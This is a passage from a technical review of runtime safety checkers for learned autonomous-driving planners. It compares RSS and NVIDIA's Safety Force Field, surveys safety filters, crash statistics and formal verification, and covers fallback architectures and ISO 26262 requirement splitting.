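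- A car that cuts in too closely has to steer back but does not have to brake. The driver it cuts in on may brake and swerve away, but may not steer towards it.
- If a car has others close on both sides, it may have no option left except its safety procedure.

In *Eliminating Collisions with Safety Force Field*, Ng says the software then picks the acceptable combination of braking and steering that least disrupts the planner's command. It can do the same for a human driver.

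The rule guarantees that a car obeying it never contributes to making a situation more dangerous, whatever others do. If everyone obeys it, and perception and control stay within their design margins, no collisions occur. The proof works because a claimed set does not grow while its owner carries out the safety procedure. If two road users start their procedures before their sets overlap, the sets cannot overlap later. Vehicles can touch only if their claimed sets overlap, so these two cannot collide.

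The safety procedure does not have to be realistic driving. For a pedestrian who is not paying attention, Nistér and colleagues suggest the procedure of running in any direction as fast as possible. The proof still holds, and the car drives more cautiously.

### How it differs from RSS

The Safety Force Field and RSS both treat absolute safety as impossible, but are meant to prevent all collisions if everyone follows the rules. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) calls the Safety Force Field a close replica of RSS and matches their terms one by one, pairing "safety procedure" with "proper response". Mobileye was defending its own product, but Suk, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*, also find the two quite similar. They cite a comparison table from Intel, which owned Mobileye,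 so their judgement is not fully independent.

For two cars in one lane, RSS and NVIDIA's model can give the same distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the follower's safety procedure is to brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the leader can brake at 8. The follower needs 50 metres to stop and the leader 25, so their claimed sets touch at a gap of 25 metres. RSS also requires 25 metres if the response time is zero. If the follower takes half a second to respond and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time, RSS requires about 40 metres. NVIDIA leaves reaction time out of its basic rule, so each manufacturer has to add enough margin for its own car's delay.

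The Safety Force Field compares the vehicles' positions at every moment until both stop, so it catches contact during braking, which the RSS distance formula can miss when the ego vehicle has the stronger brakes. It also considers forward and sideways movement together. Nistér and colleagues argue that a car sometimes has to push diagonally into a congested lane at low speed while it is still close to the car behind, both lengthwise and sideways. RSS would block this manoeuvre because both distances are too short.

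RSS includes right of way in its rules, whereas NVIDIA's Safety Force Field leaves it to separate software. If two cars are about to collide at a junction, the Safety Force Field requires both to brake, whichever has priority. An error in reading a traffic light therefore cannot switch off collision avoidance. But a car can obey the Safety Force Field and still stop in the middle of a junction, blocking other traffic.

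Mobileye's main technical complaint was that NVIDIA had not specified the safety procedure, apart from one simple example. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface*, part of its documentation for developers, lists several procedures. By default, the car freezes its steering angle and stops. It can also continue straight ahead and stop, or line up with the road before stopping. On a motorway bend, continuing straight ahead would extend the claimed set across the neighbouring lanes.

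Suk and colleagues built a version of the Safety Force Field, because NVIDIA's code was not public, and compared it with an RSS implementation in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Among well-behaved traffic, their version drove longer without an accident (2,495 time steps against 2,115 for RSS) and reached more destinations per run (1.40 against 0.30). When other vehicles were highly aggressive, the RSS car drove longer without an accident (2,594 steps against 1,886) but still reached fewer destinations (0.44 against 1.00). The comparison is weak evidence about NVIDIA's guarantee, because the team predicted the claimed sets with a neural network and used the Safety Force Field to drive the car instead of to correct another planner.

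### PC-Diffuser: filtering a plan while the network is still producing it

Ku and Lyu apply a barrier function inside the planner. A diffusion planner starts with a trajectory of random noise and removes the noise in steps until a plausible trajectory remains. PC-Diffuser corrects the trajectory at every step:

1. The network estimates what the finished trajectory will look like, and where other road users will go.
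2. The filter adds any road user who comes close to this trajectory to a list and ignores the others, such as cars parked at the roadside.
3. A conventional controller calculates the steering and acceleration that the car would need to follow the trajectory.
4. The filter keeps this steering and changes the speed as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition for everyone on the list.
5. The software adds some noise back, and the network continues from the corrected trajectory.

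Because the filter changes only the speed, its conditions cannot conflict as steering conditions can, and stopping satisfies all of them. The car also stays on the network's path. In one test, an unprotected left turn, the car using PC-Diffuser waited for the oncoming cars to pass and then turned, while a rival method that could change the path avoided them by swerving into their lane.

The researchers tested the method on nuPlan, the benchmark based on recorded traffic. The unmodified planner had collided in 68 scenarios from a standard set, and they used all of these. With PC-Diffuser, the collision rate fell from 100% to 10.29%, or seven scenarios. Five versions of rival methods collided in 74% to 89% of cases. The rivals' percentages fit a set of 70 scenarios better than one of 68, but the difference is too small to affect the ranking.

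The 100% baseline results from the selection and does not reflect the planner's normal driving. Some of the improvement could also be due to chance, since a planner that starts from random noise may not repeat every collision. On two broader test sets, Ku and Lyu report only nuPlan's overall score, which combines safety, progress and comfort. It rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on one and from 0.69 to 0.78 on the other, so the filter did not make driving worse overall. They attribute the remaining collisions to simulated cars that sometimes surround the ego vehicle unnaturally.

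Filtering only the finished trajectory gave a collision rate of 16.91%, so most of the benefit did not require intervening at every step. That version took 1.5 times as long as the unmodified planner. The full version, which intervened at every step, took five times as long and produced two plans per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres between plans.

PC-Diffuser's formal guarantee is weaker than its results might suggest. Its barrier is the distance between the vehicles minus a margin, and the proof assumes that the car can reduce its speed to zero instantly. With a rate constant of 1 per second, the barrier condition would first restrict a car travelling at 15 metres per second when it was 15 metres from the limit. The car would then have to brake at 15 metres per second squared, about twice what the tyres can supply. The condition also counts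 only the ego vehicle's movement, so it cannot guarantee safety if another vehicle drives into a stationary ego vehicle.

### The neuro-symbolic guard

The guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues corrects the final command of a finished network. It has five rules:

- Do not drive into an obstacle on the planned path.
- Keep to the urban speed limit.
- Stop at a red light.
- Yield to pedestrians who are crossing or about to cross.
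- Steer less sharply at higher speeds, so that the tyres keep their grip.

The first four rules limit throttle and brake. For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can stop at the line, √(2bd), where b is the assumed deceleration and d is the distance to the line. The guard brakes if the car is going faster than this. With 10 metres left and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 10 metres per second. Because no rule combines throttle and brake with steering, the guard can find the nearest allowed command by lowering any value that is too high to its limit. The team derives the limits from stopping distances but does not prove that a safe car stays safe, as one would for a control barrier function.

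The guard uses both cameras and radar to detect obstacles. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it. The guard braked because the radar detected a solid object that the cameras had not recognised. When the network steers around an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower strip of road so that it does not block the manoeuvre.

The researchers tested the guard in CARLA on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and the other uses unfamiliar ones. They used TransFuser v6 as the network and drove each route three times.

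They report that the guard improves task success by 15% in relative terms. On unfamiliar routes, success rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, which is 10.6 percentage points, or 32 more successes in 300 runs. The baseline is the same network without the guard, but the team took its score from the benchmark's public leaderboard and ran only the guarded version itself. The network's weights and the test procedure were the same, so the guard probably accounts for most of the difference. Running the baseline on the same computers would have shown how much of the difference came from variation between runs.

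The reported reduction in collisions of up to 53% is also relative. It refers to collisions with pedestrians, which fell from about 19 runs to 9. Collisions with fixed parts of the surroundings fell from 15.0% to 7.7% of runs, and collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%.

On familiar routes, the guard lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 92.3%. On Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, it lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8% and the driving score from 94.5 to 89. The network already did well there, which left the guard little to correct.

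### When corrections lead nowhere

A filter checks only whether the next command is safe, so a series of corrections can take the car off its planned path, as in the swerve into the oncoming lane. A filter that can only slow the car avoids this problem but may leave the car stuck. With the guard, the share of runs that exceeded the time limit rose by five to eight percentage points.

Another objection, from Suk and colleagues, is that a filter attached to a crude planner does nothing until danger is imminent and then intervenes abruptly. The worked example shows that this depends on the rate constant, since a lower value makes the braking start earlier and last longer. But the filter then also intervenes more often in situations that would have resolved themselves.

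A filter and a planner can also get stuck repeating the same proposal and correction. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case with a simulated drone in an indoor maze. The network proposed an acceleration, the filter reduced it to zero, and the drone came to rest. Its sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network kept proposing the same acceleration and the filter kept reducing it to zero. Each correction was safe, but the drone never reached its goal.

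### Training the planner with or without the filter

The team added the filter only after the drone's network had learned to fly. A second network, trained with the filter in place, got through the same bend. The two networks proposed similar forward accelerations but differed in the sideways part of the command. After the filter's correction, the second network's command still had enough forward acceleration to keep the drone moving.

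Both networks learned by imitating a conventional controller that had a map of the maze. The filter moved each proposed acceleration into an ellipse of values that would keep the drone in free space. During the second network's training, the software compared the filtered command, rather than the raw proposal, with the controller's acceleration, so the network could learn how the filter would change its output. But if the filter turns many proposals into nearly the same command, the network learns little about which was better. The team therefore also compared the raw proposal with the controller's acceleration, but gave this comparison a tenth of the weight.

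Findeisen and colleagues tested the networks in six new mazes, with 108 flights for each combination of network, training data and filter setting. The table gives the number of flights that reached the goal:

| Training examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained without filter, filter added | Trained with filter, filter off | Trained without filter, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 78 | 90 |
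| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 54 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 72 | 102 |

With little training data, adding the filter after training reduced the number of successful flights from 90 to 60, while training with it gave 102. With more data, the order reversed. A well-trained network seems to cope with a filter it has never encountered, at least in these mazes. The counts are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of six, and each network started from six positions in each maze, which suggests that the starting position hardly affected the result. The first row may therefore represent only 18 separate cases, with 17 successes when the network trained with the filter and 10 when the filter was added afterwards.

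Training with the filter risks making the network rely on it. With the filter switched off, the second network reached the goal less often at every level of training, and it hit a wall in six flights. Pek's learned motorway planner depended on its safety layer even more, crashing in nine of ten scenarios without it.

With the filter on, no drone hit a wall, even before the network had learned anything, although at that stage none reached the goal either. But the walls did not move, the filter had an accurate map, and the guarantee did not cover gusts of wind. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how networks and filters work together than of how safe a filter would make a car in traffic.

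The evidence for cars is thinner, but it also suggests that networks do better when trained with the safety filter in place. In *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing* (2023), a network learned to follow the racing line of a simulated track. When trained without a barrier-function filter, it needed about 11 rounds to complete the track, compared with 5 when trained with one. *Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic* (2022) reports a success rate of 98.3% for the best network trained with a safety layer and 94.9% for a pre-trained network that received the layer later. But another network trained with the layer, but lacking a component that helps it focus on relevant vehicles, reached only 93.9%, so the timing of the layer's addition was not the only influence.

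Developers can also use the filter's interventions to improve a finished network. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), a simulated car lost grip in a roundabout, and its network could not bring it back into the lane. The researchers retrained the network over 25 rounds, keeping its behaviour as close as possible to the original, and it then recovered from the skid without help from the safety controller. The car was alone on the road, so the test did not show whether the method would work in traffic.

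## The argument for checking an AI planner, and what has been proved

RSS, TUM's method and safety filters all rely on a component that is much simpler than the planner it limits. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, explain that this appeals to engineers because they only have to verify the simpler component, whatever algorithm the planner uses.

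The argument that such a component makes an AI-driven car safer has six premises:

1. Developers cannot verify or test a learned planner thoroughly enough on its own.
2. They can verify a small set of rules.
3. Every command passes through the checker before the car acts on it.
4. The checker receives a correct picture of the road.
5. A safe fallback exists whenever the checker rejects a proposal.
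6. The checker's interventions prevent more harm than they cause.

If developers could test a planner thoroughly, a checker might still prevent some crashes, but they would need it less. If they could not verify the rules, the checker would add another unverified program to the car. The other four premises concern the rest of the vehicle and the traffic around it, and verifying the rules cannot make them true.

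### How far a test car would have to drive

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for RSS partly on statistical grounds. If a car has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour of driving, and testers drive it for 1/p hours, the chance that they see no fatal accident is (1 − p)^(1/p). They prove that this chance is at least e⁻², or 13.5%, whenever p is below 0.1. When p is very small, it is close to e⁻¹, or 37%. A car that has a fatal accident once every million hours therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a million-hour test without one, in which case the testers could not distinguish it from a car that never has any.

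The Mobileye researchers estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a million hours covers 30 million miles. The researchers think society will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer, a target inspired by air bags and aviation standards. Testing for that would take 30 billion miles.

Even these distances are minimums. To be 95% confident that the true rate of fatal accidents is below p per hour, testers need about 3/p hours without one, or 90 million miles for the human rate. That human rate is a round figure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, recorded 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, or about one per 80 million. To show a rate below that, testers would need about 240 million miles without a death.

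Adding a single line of code to the planning software could introduce a new failure, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the whole test has to start again after any change. Developers change a learned planner much more than that each time they retrain it.

They also reject the usual shortcuts:

- **Simulation.** A simulator may predict one planner's accident rate accurately and still be wrong about the next. Suppose the new version very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old version never did this, so nobody has tested whether the simulator reproduces how people react to it.
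- **Counting interventions by safety drivers.** Near-accidents are more common than accidents, so a test yields more of them. But a team can build up a clean record on quiet roads, and common near-accidents may not predict the rare serious ones.
- **Fixed test scenarios.** A planner that passes a list of scenarios may fail in similar ones, especially if its developers have tuned it to the list.

The lemma is sound, but it covers only one kind of event. Testers can also count injuries and minor crashes, which are far more frequent than deaths, and so learn more from the same distance driven.

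### What driverless fleets have shown

When Mobileye published the RSS paper in 2017, no company had driven 30 million miles without a driver. By June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 95%, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This implies about 3 such crashes instead of the 58 expected of human drivers, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

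This is Waymo's own analysis, but other comparisons point in the same direction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues, and Waymo gives more detailed results from the second. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes a 2026 comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund.

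| Evidence | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer claims for injury, 88% fewer for property damage |
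| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes, 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |

The claims study also compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance. The reductions were almost as large, at 90% for injuries and 86% for property damage, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference.

The IIHS comparison required more judgement because companies running automated cars had to report even trivial incidents, whereas the institute estimates that human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. Its researchers went through 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that a human driver would probably have reported. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that this left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human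 drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin.

The IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company supplied its mileage, so the results cannot support a general claim about learned planners. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently.

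There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo's main category combines them with serious injuries. Federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. A rule about the Waymo car's distance to the vehicle ahead would not have affected this crash.

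At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 3.4 deaths in 271 million miles. They would have a 15% chance of causing at most one, so a record that good would still be weak evidence of an improvement. Such statistics are far from sufficient to show a thousandfold improvement. Waymo drives a little over 4 million miles a week, and at 4 million a week it would need about 144 years to drive 30 billion miles.

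### Whether fleet data cover the next software version

Fleet statistics combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues that its results held up even though its cars' operating conditions changed substantially. In Atlanta, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. They had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with 1.2 expected at the benchmark rate. Only the figure for all injuries is informative, because drivers as safe as the benchmark would have a 30% chance of having no serious or fatal injury crashes over that distance.

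A consistent record over several years is reasonable evidence that a company's development process catches most dangerous changes. The lemma ignores this evidence because it treats every new version as a complete unknown. A company with a large fleet would also notice a serious deterioration fairly quickly. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars have 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.98 for human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, a month of driving with a new version would produce about 9 injury crashes at Waymo's current rate and 32 at the human rate. But the company would learn this from crashes on public roads, and a rare fatal flaw could stay hidden for years.

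Crash statistics can also miss a problem the company already knows about. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in several cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to motorway construction in Phoenix.

Waymo's cars use a planner and an onboard safety layer together, so their record can't show that the planner would be safe enough alone.

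The first premise is therefore too strong as a general statement. Fleet data can show that one company's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do, but they can't establish a very low death rate or show, before release, that a new planner is safe.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

The second premise is that developers can verify a small set of rules. The strictest kind of verification is a proof in which software checks every step. Selvaraj and colleagues produced such proofs for a component that limits a car's acceleration, using differential dynamic logic and a proof program called KeYmaera X. The logic can describe both continuous motion, such as a car slowing down, and separate decisions, such as whether to brake. Their safety statement has the form

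init → [M] guarantee

Here M is a short program that describes the car and its controller. The formula means that if the starting condition holds, every run of M leads only to states in which the guarantee holds. The guarantee is that the car does not exceed a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. If the critical speed is zero, this means the car stops in time for a red light or a stationary vehicle.

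M represents the planner by a single arbitrary number, the acceleration it requests. One instruction assigns any value to this number, and the next discards every run in which the value lies outside fixed limits. The proof therefore covers all planners whose requests stay within these limits, including retrained ones. A real car also has to enforce the limits, because the proof does not apply to requests outside them.

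Most of the work is finding an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after every controller cycle, and implies safety. The RSS proof by induction follows the same pattern.

An example with invented figures shows the kind of mistake this exposes. A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a point where it must stop. Its checker decides every 0.1 seconds whether to let the planner keep control. The planner may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and the emergency brakes can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared. An engineer might let the planner act freely as long as the car's current braking distance, 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, is no longer than the remaining road.

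If 26 metres remain, the checker does not intervene. A tenth of a second later, the car has covered 2 metres and is travelling at 20.2 metres per second. It now needs 25.5 metres to stop but has only 24. The condition was true before the cycle and false after it, so it is not an invariant, and an attempt to prove the rule safe would fail. The correct rule accounts for the car's movement during the next cycle, so it requires 27.5 metres.

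Selvaraj and colleagues examined five versions of the decision rule and found that subtle changes in its logic created dangerous special cases. The proofs use symbols for speeds, braking limits and cycle length, so each proof applies to many different cars.

Proofs become harder when the car has to complete a manoeuvre as well as avoid collisions. The original RSS response might keep braking and leave the car stranded in its lane. In *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022), Hasuo and colleagues extended RSS to goals such as pulling over and stopping on the hard shoulder. They divided the manoeuvre into smaller stages, derived a rule for each and combined the rules using a logic for reasoning about programs.

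### The model, the code and the assumptions

All of these proofs concern a mathematical model. A verified rule can still fail in a car for reasons that the proof does not cover:

| Subject of the proof | Example of an error | How engineers can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The rule requires 25 metres where 27.5 are necessary | An attempted proof fails |
| The code | A programmer enters the wrong sign for the acceleration | Verify the code, or generate it from the verified model |
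| The assumptions | The brakes deliver 3.5 metres per second squared on a wet road instead of 8 | Measure the car and its surroundings |

Engineers often verify the model but not the code, as in Pek's case. *Slow Down, Move Over*, the verification of RSS mentioned earlier, translated its verified model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, but that code was used for simulation, not for driving a real car.

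Engineers can also build a model from existing code. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving: Model Checking a Behavior Planner during Development* (König, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this with a planner that the supplier Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing for production cars. The planner was conventional C++ code for motorway driving, and the researchers examined the more than 1,000 lines that decide when to move into a faster lane.

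The method is model checking, in which software explores every possible sequence of events in a model and looks for one that breaks a rule. A translation program extracted the planner's logic from the code and combined it with a model of a three-lane motorway. Every second, each of the other cars could have any whole-number acceleration from −8 to +6 metres per second squared. They could also start or abandon a lane change. The model excluded only behaviour that would have caused a crash even if the ego vehicle had stayed in its lane and braked at once. The rule was that the ego vehicle must never run into a car in front of it.

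The model checker found two sequences that ended in a crash:

- **A hidden car brakes.** The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. When that car accelerated and moved out of the lane, the planner took the road to be clearing and sped up, although a car further ahead was braking hard. Tracking two or three cars would not have solved the problem, because a longer row of cars could hide the last one in the same way.
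- **Two cars merge into the same space.** The ego vehicle decided to move into the middle lane, which was free, and waited two seconds before doing so. A car from the far lane moved into the same gap in the meantime. The planner had not been looking beyond the neighbouring lane.

König and colleagues replayed both sequences with the full driving software and confirmed the errors. Ordinary testing would probably have found them too, but with considerably more effort. The errors also show that written rules can be wrong even when people can read them. Professional engineers had written this code, and nobody had noticed the mistakes.

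Finding errors was much quicker than proving their absence. A search for crashes within a limited number of steps took about 20 minutes with ten other cars. A proof needs a search with no step limit, which took 1 to 7 hours with two other cars and 5.7 days with four, and some earlier runs continued for weeks without finishing. Using more than two other cars revealed no new errors, so the smaller searches may have covered most of the situations that matter on a straight motorway.

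The team eventually proved that its rule held for a simplified planner of about 100 lines with both errors corrected, but not for the production code. The model assumed perfect sensors and control and advanced in one-second steps. The team also states that it is currently unclear what such a proof means for a real car. König and colleagues consider the method currently infeasible for most AI planners because of computing time and numerical problems, which supports the claim that developers can't verify such planners directly.

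Assumptions are the hardest part to verify because they concern the world outside the software. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, warn that a system proved correct can still fail when conditions differ from those its designers assumed. In their own example, a component corrects a faulty cruise control so that the car always stays more than 10 metres behind the car ahead. They assume that the car ahead holds a constant 50 km/h.

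If the car ahead brakes instead, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 12 metres. The car behind can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared in this example, so it needs 32 metres to stop from the same speed. Starting 10 metres behind, it hits the car ahead at about 28 km/h even if it brakes immediately. The guarantee was correct for a model that left out braking by the car ahead, the most common danger in following another car.

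The proofs by Selvaraj and colleagues have a similar limit. A separate part of the software determines the critical position, and the verified component only ensures that the car respects it. If that software places the stop line 5 metres too far away, the proof still holds, but the car will stop 5 metres too late.

The second premise therefore holds for the mathematics of a few motion rules. Fewer proofs cover the code that runs in cars, and the proofs' assumptions need a different kind of evidence.

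### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Many traffic rules concern the order of events rather than a distance. At a stop sign, for instance, a car must halt before it enters the junction. Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic, so it can express such rules precisely. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits Esterle and colleagues with formalising traffic rules in this way and checking manoeuvres against them while the car drives.

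Xu and colleagues express the RSS following distance in a temporal logic for motorways. In simplified notation, their rule is

□ ∀c₁ ∀c₂ ¬(same_lane(c₁, c₂) ∧ too_close(c₂, c₁) ∧ closes_gap(c₂))

The square means "always", ∀ means "for every", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that whenever any car c₂ is too close behind a car c₁ in the same lane, c₂ must not get any closer. "Too close" means within the RSS distance.

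The published formula has "not" before "for every" instead of after it. Read literally, it forbids only the case where every pair of cars breaks the rule at once, so a single dangerous driver would not violate it. The explanation below the formula makes the intended meaning clear, and the software probably used the intended version. But a proof program would work from the formula as written, so a machine-checked proof also depends on someone having translated the rule correctly into a formula.

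The team used its rules to guide a planner towards safe gaps in advance, rather than to check finished trajectories. In dense simulated traffic, the planner completed 87.5% of one-minute drives without this guidance and 100% with it, at almost the same average speed. A simple hand-written driving program also completed every drive, but was about 11% slower. The guidance normally assumed other cars would continue their current motion, which is much less cautious than a worst-case prediction.

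Sarwar and colleagues point out that temporal logic often describes continuous motion too coarsely. They instead use a hybrid automaton, a model with separate driving modes and equations for the motion in each. In their cruise-control example, the controller issues commands once a second, but the gap drops below the limit for accelerating after 5.22 seconds. Their software intervenes at that moment, whereas software that acted only on each full second would wait until the 6-second mark.

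### Errors that leave every distance safe

Suppose the navigation instruction is to turn left at a junction, but the planner turns the car right into an empty street. The car keeps a safe distance from everyone, stays within its steering limits and could stop at any moment. RSS, reachable sets and barrier functions would all pass the manoeuvre, even if the street were closed to traffic. *Causal Scene Narration* makes this objection to RSS and similar methods. They work with distances and speeds, and are not designed to detect a misunderstood direction or an imagined object.

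The researchers tried to fill this gap with a further rule in temporal logic. When the command is to turn left or right and the car has not yet entered the junction, the end of the planned path must point more than 20 degrees in that direction. The rule stops applying inside the junction because the car is turning there, so a correct path soon points straight ahead of it. A second rule requires the car to start moving within about 1.5 seconds of the planner applying the throttle. If either rule fails, a conventional planner takes over for at least a second.

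Neither rule was violated in 96 logged simulated drives, so the tests provide no evidence of how well the monitor detects wrong turns. The software around the monitor also permanently limited steering and throttle, which may have made the driving worse. When the researchers added the monitor to a planner that received detailed descriptions of nearby hazards, the average driving score fell from 40.5 to 35.7 out of 100. They suggest that the limits cut short sharp evasive steering, but they did not repeat the drives without the limits. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores also overlap slightly, so it is not certain that the driving got worse.

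Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, took a different approach with NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a driving network that produces a written explanation with each trajectory, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". A monitor can compare the explanation with the trajectory and raise an alarm if they don't match, without needing a separate rule for every kind of mistake.

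Checking a trajectory against its explanation works only if the explanation is right. The researchers examined 150 explanations and judged a third of them unreliable, mostly because they referred to something that was not there or was in another lane. Explanations for staying in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but those for changing lane were reliable in 16 of 42. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

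To detect mismatches automatically, the team compared a program based on fixed phrases and thresholds with four AI models. The models did much better when they received the trajectory's position relative to the lane as well as its raw coordinates. On a road that bends right, for example, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up several metres to the right of its original heading. With the lane information, the results were as follows:

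| Method | Mismatches detected (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases and thresholds, without lane information | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |

The planner produces a new trajectory every 0.1 seconds, so only the first two methods come close to keeping up. One of them detects few mismatches, and the other raises many false alarms. For one of the slower models, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%.

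The most accurate version flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories as dangerous, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. A two-second distance rule flagged four of the unsafe ones and 33 of the safe ones. Yu and colleagues tested everything on recorded examples and selected the reliable explanations by hand, so they could not show whether acting on the alarms would make a car safer.

The more accurate monitors are large learned models, which are as hard to verify as the planner they supervise. An engineer can check the 20-degree rule by hand, but it covers only turns at junctions.

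## Keeping the checker separate and having something safe to switch to

A checker with verified rules is of little use if an unsafe command can bypass it and reach the brakes and steering, or if the car has nothing safe to do after a rejection. The third and fifth premises of the argument for checking an AI planner rule out both cases. Whether these premises hold depends on how engineers arrange the planner, checker and fallback in the car, and on which parts the three share.

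### Simplex and doer/checker designs

Engineers paired complex controllers with simple ones long before learned planners existed. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a high-performance controller runs the machine inside an envelope, the set of states from which a simpler controller can still recover. Designers calculate the envelope in advance and verify the simpler controller thoroughly. If the machine is about to leave the envelope, a switch gives control to the simpler controller.

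In a doer/checker design, the doer proposes a plan and the checker tests it. The simplest version has no second controller, so the checker can only block an unsafe plan. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) points out that this leaves the car with no clear fallback. In some versions, the checker returns an example of how the plan could go wrong, and the doer tries again. But the car keeps moving while the doer replans, so TUM's method always keeps a verified manoeuvre in reserve.

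A car cannot use Simplex unchanged, because the car's safe envelope depends on traffic situations that nobody can list in advance. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends the design to cars. It uses two channels, each a complete chain from sensor data to driving commands. The main channel normally drives the car. The other, called the safety supervisor, has two parts. One monitors the main channel and decides when to switch, and the other constantly plans a safe manoeuvre so that it is ready when needed. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments.

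Both channels send their commands to the brakes and steering through a switch, which the main channel cannot bypass. The two channels therefore share the switch, brakes and steering. Törngren and colleagues assume that engineers can make the vehicle's basic systems tolerate most faults, with exceptions such as a flat tyre.

The supervisor can also fail. In the cheapest version, it sends a regular signal to the main channel to show that it is working. If the signal stops, the main channel takes the car to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable state with as little danger as possible, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. The planner has to carry out this manoeuvre unchecked. A second supervisor would avoid that, at additional cost.

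### Splitting a strict safety requirement

ISO 26262, the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards that result from faults in electrical and electronic systems. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could prevent it. The rating is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

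Törngren and colleagues expect the main driving function of a highly automated car to need the strictest level. A learned planner can hardly meet it, because engineers cannot review a network's weights as they would review code, and a network trained on examples has no complete written specification to test against.

The standard offers a way round this by letting developers split a requirement between two independent parts. They can split an ASIL D requirement in three ways:

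| One part | Other part |
|---|---|
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL D | QM |

The last row suits a learned planner because the checker takes on the full ASIL D requirement and the planner needs only ordinary quality management. But the split is valid only if each part can satisfy the original requirement by itself. Developers must also show that the parts are sufficiently independent, which includes looking for single failures that could affect both.

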